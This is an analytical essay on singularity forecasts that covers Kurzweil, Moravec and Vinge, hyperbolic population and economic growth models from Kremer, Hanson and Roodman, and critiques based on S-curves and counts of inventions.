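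The predicted date also depends on the assumed price of the computer. A buyer with $20 million can afford 20,000 times as much computing as a buyer with $1,000, a difference of about 14 doublings. Forecasts of brain-scale computing can therefore differ by more than a decade even if they use the same estimate of the brain's computing power and the same growth rate.

Moravec's forecasts show how these factors can offset each other. In the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to perform 10¹³ operations a second by 2020 or 2030. By the late 1990s his target was ten times the power at a tenth of the price, or a hundred times as much computing per dollar. He still expected computers to reach it by about 2030, because the cost of computing had started to fall faster.

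Vinge argues that if researchers have greatly underestimated the brain's computing power, the singularity might never come. He reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's power. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, which could leave the computers of the time short by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge thought, people might never manage to automate the complex work of hardware design, and growth would then level off. The delays in the table apply only if hardware can keep improving for decades without help from human-level machines.

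### Where the software was to come from

Kurzweil expects researchers to copy the brain's design by scanning it in fine detail, working out what each region computes, and running improved versions of those methods on faster hardware. They can start by cutting a frozen brain into very thin slices and recording every connection. He predicted in 2001 that by around 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would scan living brains from inside the capillaries. His example of the step after scanning is Lloyd Watts's model of part of the human hearing system, which can locate and identify sounds in real time.

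In 2005 Kurzweil reported models and simulations of about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected a detailed understanding of all of them within twenty years, effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and computers that could pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s. He didn't expect the blood-cell-sized robots until around 2030, so most of this work would have to rely on cruder scans.

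Kurzweil argues that the task is manageable because the brain's initial design must be compact. The human genome holds only about a billion bytes, or about 100 million without its repetition, while a full scan of one brain would contain thousands of trillions. Experience adds the rest, so engineers could copy the design and let the machine learn, without copying every connection.

This argument is good evidence that the brain contains a lot of repetition, but weaker evidence of how hard the design is to understand. The genome works only inside a cell that can read it, and an embryo grows through chemical interactions that the genome does not specify step by step. Working out what a short set of instructions produces can take far longer than writing the instructions down.

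Machine learning was the second source. Kurzweil expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s, and then to work through all the world's literature. Machines would also have an advantage over human students because they can copy what they learn. He and his colleagues had spent years training one computer on thousands of hours of recordings to recognize speech, and another computer could then load the result in seconds. This was one reason he expected machines to surpass human intelligence soon after they matched it.

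Moravec's 1998 paper links learning more closely to cheap hardware. Programs that read printed text became useful at about 10 MIPS, when programmers still specified by hand which parts of each letter to look for. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec also uses hardware to explain why AI disappointed people for so long. Between 1960 and 1990, research groups mostly bought cheaper computers instead of more powerful ones, so a typical AI program ran on about 1 MIPS throughout. Computing power then rose to 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to recognize speech and drive across the country. The timing fits his view that software follows hardware, but researchers also had three decades to find better methods.

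Moravec did not expect to get the software by copying the brain. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, considered the study of working brains too slow, and he thought programs that imitate rational thought had solved only about a millionth of the problem. He proposed to repeat the evolution of animal minds with robots, in four generations:

- The first (2000–2010) follows fixed programs, with about the brainpower of a reptile.
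- The second (2010–2020) learns from its own successes and failures.
- The third (2020–2030) simulates the world around it, so it can rehearse a task before trying it.
- The fourth (2030–2040) adds reasoning and language and has the general competence of a human.

Each generation would be useful enough to sell, and the sales would pay for the next. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, argues that this route needs no great theories, because natural intelligence also evolved in small steps through animals that could survive. He compares the memory of large computers with the number of neurons in the largest nervous systems, and finds that computers gained about as much in a decade as animals did in a hundred million years. By that measure, engineers are repeating the evolution of the mind ten million times faster than it first happened. But the comparison covers only the room available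 for programs, so it does not show how fast engineers can find programs worth putting there.

Vinge was less confident about software. In 1993 he expected many false starts, so he thought intelligent machines would arrive only after hardware became substantially more powerful than the brain. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) half-jokingly proposed a law under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount to what software can do, so exponential growth in computing would produce only linear progress in software. A computer as powerful as the brain might still be far from human intelligence.

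### Merger, succession and other routes

Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge all expect greater-than-human intelligence in the twenty-first century, but they disagree about what happens to people.

| Author | Main route | Date | What happens to biological intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | People merge with machines modelled partly on the brain | Singularity around 2045 | It survives, but by 2100 it is a tiny share of the total |
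| Moravec | Robots reach and then pass human ability | 2030–2050 | Machines take over its work, support it for a while, and eventually replace it |
| Vinge | Any of several, including AI and enhanced humans | 2005–2030 | It loses its leading role soon afterwards, with outcomes from extinction to people becoming their own successors |

Kurzweil expects people to extend their minds with tiny robots in the brain, and he sees existing neural implants as the start of this process. He assumes that biological intelligence has a fixed capacity and that the machine part at least doubles every year. If the two parts were equal at first, the biological part would be about a thousandth of the total after ten years and a millionth after twenty. Kurzweil accepts this consequence and predicts that nonbiological intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by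 the end of the century. He still calls the result human because it would grow out of human civilization and design. People who refuse enhancement could live on, and looking after them would take only a trivial part of the machines' capacity.

The merger also raises a question of identity, which Kurzweil discusses in the 2001 essay without settling. Suppose doctors replace his neurons a few at a time with artificial ones that work the same way, and he feels like himself after every operation. The end result is the same as if they had copied his brain into a machine and then destroyed the original, and he does not think such a copy would be him. On the other hand, his body already replaces its particles all the time. If gradual replacement does not preserve the person, then machines would slowly succeed humans in Kurzweil's merger.

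Moravec openly welcomes the prospect of machines replacing humans. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that human DNA would be "out of a job" once machines could carry on culture and build their own successors. He argues that robots will displace people from essential work by doing it better and more cheaply, and could then displace them from existence "rather quickly". This does not alarm him much, because he thinks of the machines as humanity's children. People could arrange a comfortable retirement by building "tame" superintelligences to support them for a time, but he expects the future to belong to the "wild" ones. According to Elon University's record of a 1995 interview, he predicted that by 2040 there would be no job that people do better than robots. The Futurist (1999) reports that he expected humanity's retirement as early as 2050.

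Kurzweil's "merger" and Moravec's "succession" overlap. According to the description of Moravec (1999), *Robot*, Moravec also expected many people to become "ex humans" by uploading their minds into computers. In 1993 he wrote that humanity would have either produced a worthy successor or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view. Both expect nearly all intelligence to be nonbiological eventually. They differ more over whether today's people will have a lasting place in that future.

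Moravec's economic argument is a problem for Kurzweil. If machines displace people because they work better and more cheaply, they have the same advantage over a hybrid whose biological part contributes almost nothing. Kurzweil expects machines to respect their biological heritage, but he does not explain what would make them do so. The case for merger is stronger in the early stages, when human brains can still do things that machines cannot.

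Vinge makes that case for the early stages. He lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, become a superhuman intelligence.
- People work so closely with computers that the combination counts as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

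Vinge considers improving human intelligence with computers much easier than building it from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He suggests chess teams that combine a person and a computer, and software that helps a group think better than its members could alone. The number of possible routes also makes him more confident. But the first three, he notes, depend largely on better hardware, so a slowdown in computing would delay all three.

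Vinge doesn't think starting from humans makes the outcome safe. Enhanced people might form a sinister elite, and they would keep competitive instincts that a newly designed machine might lack. Even in the best case, in which humans become their own successors and live indefinitely, he thinks a mind would have to keep growing to avoid repeating itself. It might eventually have little in common with the person it once was.

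He also doubts that speed alone would produce a much greater intelligence. He calls a human-equivalent mind running a million times faster "weakly superhuman". He suggests that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of experience without reaching any human insight. Brain-scale computing power may therefore be enough for a fast human-like mind but not for a deeper one, and neither Kurzweil's nor Moravec's calculation estimates how much more the deeper one would need.

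## Acceleration in population and economic growth

Kurzweil's feedback loop depends on computers, which contributed little to invention before the mid-twentieth century. Economists have described an older loop that depends on people, in which a larger population comes up with more ideas and better technology supports a larger population. If both effects hold, growth is hyperbolic, which is a stronger claim than Kurzweil's double exponential. Researchers can also check this loop against estimates of population and output, without having to choose which historical events count as milestones.

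### More people, more ideas

The best-known model of this loop comes from an economist, Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He starts from the fact that an idea costs the same to invent however many people use it, so a world with twice as many potential inventors should improve its technology faster for everyone. His simplest model has three assumptions:

- Output is Ap^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is a number between 0 and 1. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before.
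- Population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence. If α is 2/3, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people.
- Each person is equally likely to invent something, so technology grows at the rate gp, where g is research productivity per person.

Together these give

(1/p) dp/dt = [g/(1 − α)] p

so the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. The solution is p = p₀/[1 − gp₀t/(1 − α)], where p₀ is the starting population, and it becomes infinite when t = (1 − α)/(gp₀). The result needs both halves of the loop. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of how many people there were, population would grow only exponentially.

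Kremer also shows that growth can stay hyperbolic when ideas get harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate of population is proportional to p^α, or roughly p^(2/3), and population still goes to infinity at a finite date. Evidence of falling research productivity therefore does not by itself refute the model, as long as better technology keeps increasing the number of researchers.

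Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. In his main regression, each extra billion people was associated with an extra 0.52 percentage points of annual population growth, and growth was close to zero when population was close to zero, as the model requires. Average growth also rose over the long run, from about 0.04 percent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to about 0.07 percent a year between AD 1 and 1600.

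Kremer's second test uses regions that lost contact with one another when rising seas covered the land bridges at the end of the ice age. Larger regions started with more people, so they should have progressed faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would fall in this order only one time in 24.

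The island test has very few cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available to farmers. The model fits the regions' ranking better than their actual population densities. To reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer needs a feedback about six times as strong as the one in his regression. Even then, the model gives the Americas 0.06 people per square kilometre in 1500, compared with 0.36 in his source.

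### The formula that ended in November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, had proposed hyperbolic population growth in 1960. They argued that animals mostly compete as their numbers rise, whereas people can communicate and so cooperate against nature. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they fitted their equation to 24 published estimates of world population between AD 0 and 1958. The result was

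N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. With an exponent so close to 1, each doubling takes about half of the time that remains, so infinitely many doublings fit in before 2026.87. The three researchers named the day as Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes they were joking.

The table compares the formula at the middle of each year with United Nations estimates.

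| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Difference | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% above the formula | 1.9% a year |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 12% below | 3.8% a year |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 72% below | 16% a year |

In early October 2026, five weeks before the date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people. The actual population is about 8.3 billion.

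The forecast appeared to hold for more than thirty years, although population growth stopped accelerating during that time. Umpleby titled a 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. Kremer's figures give actual growth of 2.0 percent a year in the 1960s, when the formula implies 1.6 percent. The two rates were about equal in the 1970s, and in the 1980s actual growth was 1.8 percent, compared with the formula's 2.4 percent. The total stayed above the curve for another two decades because growth had been so fast in the 1950s and 1960s. The failure of a hyperbolic forecast therefore shows in the growth rate long before it shows in the total.

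The loop broke when better technology stopped leading to more births. Kremer explains this with a fuller version of his model, in which population takes time to respond to technology. Women can have only so many children, so once technology improves fast enough, population cannot grow quickly enough to absorb all the gains, and income per person rises. People with high incomes tend to have smaller families, partly because they spend more on each child's education and because time spent raising children costs them more in lost wages. Acceleration therefore eventually breaks the loop that produced it, even without famine or a shortage of land.

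The other half of the loop may still work, since people still invent things and everyone can use them. Kremer fits one version of the model to both ancient population growth and modern productivity growth. In this version, technology eventually grows twice as fast as population, so a population that grows by 1 percent a year sustains technological growth of 2 percent. If the population stops growing, technology still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

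### Hanson's growth modes

Falling birth rates stopped population from following a hyperbola, but output could in principle have kept accelerating. The economist Robin Hanson therefore studied world product, the total value of everything people produce. He also questioned whether the acceleration was smooth. In Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he describes history as a few growth modes, each a long period of roughly steady exponential growth that ends when a much faster mode takes over. His preferred fit, from a revision of May 2000, has three:

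| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part of the economy | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times as fast as the growth of animal brains |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 (projected) | About 140 times |

To predict a fourth mode, Hanson assumes that it will speed up growth about as much as an earlier transition did. Dividing 6.3 years by the three factors in the table gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. To get a date, he assumes that the industrial mode will last as many doublings as an earlier mode. The results range from 1976 to 2120. Two of them, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he wrote, and he settles on "within the next century".

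The forecast depends heavily on how the model combines the growth modes. In a June 1998 e-mail under the heading *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson expected the next doubling time to be between one month and four years. A sum of four exponentials fits almost as well as his preferred model, and with it the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The abstract of Hanson's later version gives a doubling time "measured in days". All these figures are based on only two past transitions between economic modes, or three if the rise of brains is included.

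The industrial mode in Hanson's preferred model, with a doubling time of 6.3 years, is also faster than any growth the world has seen. World product was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote. He interpreted this as the middle of a slow transition from farming to industry, so growth should have kept speeding up. His parameters imply that world product would rise about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but on more recent estimates it only doubled. The 6.3-year figure, from which every forecast of a doubling time in weeks starts, has therefore failed an early test.

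Hanson thinks machine intelligence could start a new growth mode because it would remove the limit that the supply of workers places on growth. Firms can build factories quickly, but extra factories are little use without people to run them, and it takes two decades to raise a worker. If computers could do most human work, firms could manufacture workers too. Hanson notes that computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years for decades, and he cites formal models in which machine labour cuts the economy's doubling time to a year or less. In his account, fast-growing industries normally slow down once the size of the economy limits them, and a new mode begins only when one of them changes the economy enough to speed up everything else. He takes his date for computers that match the brain from Moravec and Kurzweil, so his work does not independently confirm their timing.

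### Roodman's model of random history

Hanson found that a single hyperbola fitted much worse than his modes, with an average error of 10 percent against 1.7 percent. The hyperbola also became infinite in 2004. David Roodman, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thought such comparisons treated chance too crudely. A plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, which then affects all later growth.

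Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, therefore modelled history as a feedback process with random shocks. The growth rate of world product in his model is approximately

growth rate = sy^B + δ + random shocks

where y is world product, s sets the strength of the feedback, and δ covers steady gains and losses such as depreciation. The important number is B. If it is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks, and if it is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. From data going back to 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. An economy ten times as large then grows about three and a half times as fast.

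Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an infinite economy merely possible, but in his model it is almost certain. Starting from world product in 2019, the median date at which it becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability that this never happens is about 10⁻⁶⁹. Roodman does not believe this literally, because the model leaves out limits such as the time people take to adopt an invention. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language companion, he takes the result as a sign that the economy is unstable. When he adds natural resources that production uses up, the economy shoots up and then collapses.

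Roodman gives a simple example of why a feedback loop that includes technology speeds up. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. People invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. With four times as much to invest, each input now grows from two units to six, and output rises ninefold to 36. Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that technology and population grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. Roodman argues that economists have no equally simple theory of why growth per person in the richest countries has been so steady for two centuries.

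The steadiness is still evidence against his forecast. From earlier data alone, his model puts the actual world product of 1820 at the 95th percentile of its predictions. The next two data points are also unusually high, but all four since 1990 are unusually low. A smooth curve with his exponent that reaches infinity in 2047 would be growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019 and nearly 9 percent now. World product actually grew 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over that period. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* shows the same slowdown in how long each doubling of world output has taken since AD 0. The time falls from 1,000 years to 15 for the doubling that ended in 1975, but the next doubling took 20.

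The predicted date is also less certain than a good fit suggests. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen's hyperbolic extrapolation gives a date of about 2040. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that with a slightly larger exponent, the population data can fit a hyperbola that ends around 2100. Because growth has slowed, fitting a hyperbola to newer data tends to give a later date.

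### How much can ancient data show?

All these models use the same few estimates of population in the distant past. Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population atlas Kremer also relied on: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The output figures add little independent evidence for early periods, because until about 1800 they mostly follow population. DeLong (1998), whose series of world product Hanson used, estimated income per person in the distant past from population growth. Roodman's series starts with 4 million people, each at a subsistence income of $400 a year.

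Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, uses this weakness to question whether growth ever accelerated smoothly. He thinks Kremer's main regression shows only that population growth is faster now than it used to be, which was already known. Several separate jumps would produce the same result. He also collects radiocarbon evidence that farming sped up population growth in different regions at different times. If so, a smooth world curve could be the sum of sudden local changes. Garfinkel considers Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative, but he finds it more likely that growth in each era was irregular and stayed below a rough ceiling.

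Kremer's own table gives Garfinkel some support. Population tripled between 1000 BC and 200 BC, growing by about 0.14 percent a year. Between AD 1 and 1000 it grew by only about 0.04 percent a year, although it was larger throughout that millennium than at any earlier time. Kremer can attribute this to shocks, and he does find a significant link between population and growth in most periods after 4000 BC. Still, the pattern can reverse for as long as a thousand years, which makes it a poor guide to the next thirty years.

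In the discussion below Garfinkel's essay, Roodman replies that Garfinkel tests too narrow a claim. Kremer's simplest model has the growth rate exactly proportional to size, so B equals 1, but any B above zero eventually leads to infinity. Roodman also complains that people judge by eye whether jumps or a smooth curve fit better, without saying what kind of random error they expect. Another participant points out that Hanson's preferred model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three, so a closer fit is partly to be expected and is weaker evidence for the model.

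Roodman accepts that growth may well have come in jumps, and he thinks explosive growth is still possible if it did. If each growth mode is a hundred times as fast as the last, a few more would take the doubling time down to seconds. But jumps make the forecast much weaker. On a smooth hyperbola, the size of the economy is enough to cause an explosion, whereas each jump needs its own cause, and earlier jumps do not show that there will be another.

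In the 2015 working paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an explosion in modern statistics instead. He asked how easily computers can replace other inputs to production. If they can do so easily, cheap computing lets the economy grow without waiting for more workers, so productivity should accelerate and a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital. If they cannot, the parts of the economy that computers do not improve hold back the rest. Some of his indicators, including capital's share of income, moved in the direction expected before a singularity, but productivity growth had not accelerated, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His tests avoid the problem of ancient data, but they describe an economy in which computers still needed people for most tasks, so they cannot rule out a later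 change in how much computers can replace.

### Could AI take the place of population growth?

If falling birth rates stopped the loop, machines that do the work of researchers might restart it. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* briefly argues that population growth limits the economy only while it needs human labour. The income effect that stopped Kremer's loop has no obvious equivalent for machines, because companies do not build fewer computers as they get richer. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion.

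Recent models include AI in the equation for new ideas. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) describes one by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which AI labour equals the number of computers multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A. The rate at which A improves is then proportional to A^(1 + λ − β), where λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, software would improve more slowly than exponentially. With AI researchers, growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is larger than β, even if the number of computers stays fixed.

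Ord thinks this makes infinite growth look easier than it is. Each round of improvement takes some time, and a quantity can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time per round shrinks towards zero. He also shows that replacing the power of A with A log A produces only double exponential growth, as a similar term does in Kurzweil's network model. The simple model also assumes that AI does all the research, and it describes more efficient labour rather than greater intelligence.

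A growing supply of AI researchers could speed up technology without any of these extreme curves. In Kremer's fitted version, the long-run growth of technology depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. With a human population in the billions, that number grew by a percent or two a year. AI labour could grow much faster as long as companies can add chips and electricity. But for the whole economy to speed up as much, machines would also have to replace people in construction, transport and the other work that turns ideas into output.

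## The case against a law of acceleration

Critics can accept much of the record of accelerating change and still reject Kurzweil's law. Some think the acceleration has already ended, or soon will, because all growth eventually reaches a limit. Historians of technology object that people kept the best-documented trend going on purpose, so it is poor evidence of how technology develops by itself. Others grant that AI methods may improve quickly but expect hospitals, courts and factories to change as slowly as they did with earlier inventions.

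### Modis and the S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster, collected much of the historical data that Kurzweil used in his 2005 book and thinks Kurzweil misread it. Modis (2012) argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that growth under competition is logistic, because its rate depends on both how much has already grown and how much room is left.

Modis accepts that new methods replace old ones, but he rejects the fourth step of Kurzweil's argument, that these replacements keep computing power growing exponentially. In his view, the small S-curves together trace a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and each wave looked like a fresh start until few elements were left to find.

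The elements are a favourable example for Modis because their number is fixed by nature, whereas nobody knows how many ways of computing there are. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports Kurzweil's reply that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. Kurzweil thereby concedes that growth levels off, but his forecast can still hold if the ceiling is far enough away.

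The historian Michael Bess argues in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* that accelerating progress must soon reach a ceiling, but his calculation uses faster growth than Kurzweil assumes. Kurzweil expected as much progress in the 14 years after 2000 as in the whole twentieth century, and the same again in the next seven. Bess keeps halving the interval until a century's worth of change takes about eight hours. This is hyperbolic growth, because intervals that halve forever add up to only 28 years. Kurzweil assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which gives intervals of about 13, 7, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the fifteenth still takes about a year.

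### The date of the peak

Modis looks for the ceiling in the historical record. He grouped events from several published and private lists into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. He then defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all 28 are equally important, the change that each brings is

change = I / (years until the next milestone)

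where I is the same constant for every milestone. Milestones that crowd together therefore count as faster change.

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve to these values. The logistic fitted only slightly better, but the two curves gave very different forecasts, as the version he published in 2012 shows.

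| Milestone | Logistic forecast | Exponential forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The logistic fit puts the peak rate of change in the mid-1990s, while the exponential fit predicts a new milestone every six days by 2022. The first three dates predicted by the exponential fit passed without a milestone. In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis counts this in favour of the logistic fit.

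The exponential fit failed, but Kurzweil proposed a different curve. Modis plotted change against each milestone's number in the sequence, not its date. If change doubles with each milestone while the gaps between milestones halve, growth is hyperbolic in calendar time, which Kurzweil also rejects. The test does not rule out an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of a decade or two.

Modis had suggested AI as a candidate for the 2033 milestone, but he now dates its arrival to 2023. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he repeats the analysis with 14 milestones in human history, starting with the domestication of fire, and expects the next one between 2050 and 2052.

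He has also changed his estimate of how much AI adds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, Modis (2023) expected AI to add somewhat less than the internet did, but in the 2025 paper he expects it to add slightly more. The reversal is small. He calculates change by dividing the constant by the gap between milestones, so AI adds more than the internet if the next milestone comes within 28 years and less if it takes longer. His two fits of 2025 put the wait at 27 and 29 years.

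His data do not yet contain a peak. These are the most recent gaps between his major milestones:

| From | To | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance | Industrial revolution | 287 years |
| Industrial revolution | Modern physics, electricity and cars | 103 years |
| Modern physics, electricity and cars | Nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor | 46 years |
| Nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor | Internet and genome sequencing | 46 years |
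| Internet and genome sequencing | AI | 28 years |

The last gap is the shortest on the list, so by his measure change has never been faster. The decline appears only in the part of the curve that he extrapolates. The earlier data give the decline some support, since the gaps used to shrink by more than half each time, then did not shrink at all, and most recently shrank by about 40 percent. But two gaps are very little evidence, and they depend on how he dates AI. If he had chosen 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the last gap would be 17 years.

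The method gives a usable test. If the next gap also shrinks by 40 percent, an event as important as AI will arrive around 2040, which would count against Modis. If no such event comes until the 2050s, that would support him. Someone would still have to judge whether the event was important enough. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) calls the method a heuristic and says only that complexity "may be" at its peak.

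The 2026 paper also gives a physical reason to expect a peak. Cream poured into coffee is easy to describe while it floats on top and again once it has dissolved, but it forms complicated swirls in between. Modis treats complexity as the rate at which entropy, or disorder, increases, so complexity rises and then falls as entropy approaches its maximum. This works for a closed cup, but human society takes in energy from the Sun, which has billions of years of fuel left, so the analogy gives no reason to expect the peak in our lifetimes.

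A link with population would give Modis a more specific mechanism. He finds that the number of people added to the world each year peaked in 1997, and that the complexity curve follows population growth by about 25 years, roughly the time a newborn needs to start contributing. Kremer's model gives a reason to expect such a connection. But almost any two hump-shaped curves of similar width will match if one can be shifted in time, and most of the decline in complexity that Modis uses in the comparison has not happened yet.

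### How well do S-curves predict?

Modis has had clear successes. In the late 1980s, when some people feared that AIDS would threaten human survival, he fitted an S-curve to the share of American deaths caused by the disease. The curve levelled off at 2.3 percent in the late 1990s, and the data up to 1998 followed it closely.

Other ceilings turned out to be too low. In 2005 Modis concluded that internet use in the United States had levelled off at 72 percent of the population. Fisher and Severini put the figure at around 92 percent and still rising. In 2012 Modis expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to increase at most another eightfold before growth stopped in the late 2020s. His newest data point was an Intel chip with about 3 billion transistors, which implies a ceiling of about 25 billion. In 2021 Apple sold a processor with 57 billion, more than twice that, though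 the comparison is not exact because Apple's chip includes a large graphics unit.

He also placed American economic output at the midpoint of a logistic S-curve in 2013, after which each year's increase should be smaller than the last. But inflation-adjusted output grew by considerably more in the ten years after 2013 than in the ten years before, although the recession of 2008–2009 held back growth in the earlier decade.

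Modis's answer to Kurzweil's cascade depends on a second way to locate a ceiling. In his construction, the small S-curves are longest around the middle of the large one and get shorter as it nears its ceiling. A worker who noticed that product names on computer boxes were changing three times as often as before could conclude that the technology was about 87 percent exhausted. Modis applied this to Microsoft Windows and expected that line of development to end by the late 2020s, because Windows XP had lasted longest and its successors were being replaced sooner. Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP had.

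The deeper problem is that early data barely constrain a logistic curve's ceiling. Modis fits one curve to world population in the twentieth century and gets a ceiling of roughly 10 billion. He fits another to world population since the time of Christ and gets 1,750 billion, with an uncertainty of up to 75 percent. Fisher and Severini accept logistic growth as a reasonable assumption for a percentage, which cannot exceed 100, but object that applying it to all of history assumes the limit it is supposed to find.

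The supply of electricity could also limit the growth of computing. *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor to achieve the point* (Lahoz-Beltra, 2014) estimates that the internet used about 2 percent of the world's electricity and would need all of it by about 2063. The paper's own assumptions imply a much earlier date. If stored data doubled every two years and each byte always needed the same energy, the internet would have needed all the world's electricity by about 2024. This did not happen because computers became more efficient. Efficiency can't improve forever, so electricity does constrain computing, but predicting when computing will reach that limit requires a forecast of efficiency as well as demand.

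Jin, Ni, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, apply several logistic curves to AI itself. They find that the present wave grew fastest around 2024 and expect it to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless researchers make a theoretical breakthrough. Continued rapid progress in the late 2030s would count against their forecast, unless it came from a new theory. Kurzweil expects a breakthrough of that kind to replace the fading wave.

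A few supporters of long-run acceleration now also expect it to end. *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity* says the rate of change has grown hyperbolically through the history of life and civilization, but compares the coming decades to the 1960s, when world population growth stopped accelerating.

### Huebner's count of inventions

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, used a more direct measure of innovation than the gaps between milestones. For his 2005 paper *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, he took about 7,200 events from the reference book *The History of Science and Technology* and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate rose from the Renaissance until 1873 and then fell. By 2005 it was about seven events per billion people a year, roughly the same as in 1600.

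Huebner checked this against American patents, which peaked around 1915 relative to the country's population. He then compared a model in which technology grows exponentially with one in which it approaches an economic limit, beyond which further inventions are not worth their cost. The second model fitted better. In that model, technology was at 85 percent of the limit in 2005, and he expected it to reach 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038.

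If Huebner is right, better tools have not made people more inventive since the nineteenth century, which contradicts the first step of Kurzweil's argument. But Huebner divides by population, and the world had about twelve times as many people in 2005 as in 1600, so the same rate per head means about twelve times as many inventions a year. As in Kremer's model, the total is the better measure of how fast technology improves. The rate per head is closer to research productivity, which can fall while technology keeps accelerating. Lahoz-Beltra confuses the two measures when he cites Huebner for a decline in the number of patents.

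Kurzweil told *New Scientist* that the list of events was arbitrary and could not measure innovation. The futurist John Smart replied to Huebner that more and more innovation happens inside machines, where historians rarely notice it. A new car contains hundreds of improvements in software, sensors and materials that a reference book would not list separately. Historians also need time to see which recent inventions matter, so such a book will tend to list too few from the last few decades. This bias can't easily explain a decline that began in the 1870s, though a gradual shift from single inventions to improvements within large systems might.

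Patents are a weak check on the list. The number granted depends on what the law allows, how strict the examiners are and whether companies prefer secrecy, as well as on how much people invent. The trend has also reversed. The United States granted about 43,000 patents in 1915, or 430 per million residents, and about 145,000 to American inventors alone in 2014, or roughly 450 per million. Huebner could answer that recent patents cover smaller advances, but then he could no longer use the earlier decline as evidence. A rising count of important inventions per head would refute him if it used a constant standard of importance, but nobody has found a convincing way to apply one.

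### Moore's law as a shared target

While Modis and Huebner look for a natural limit to growth, many historians doubt that the trend was natural in the first place. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that a steady technological trend can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which firms believe the trend will continue, invest enough to keep up with it, and so make it continue. Moore came to describe his own law in similar terms.

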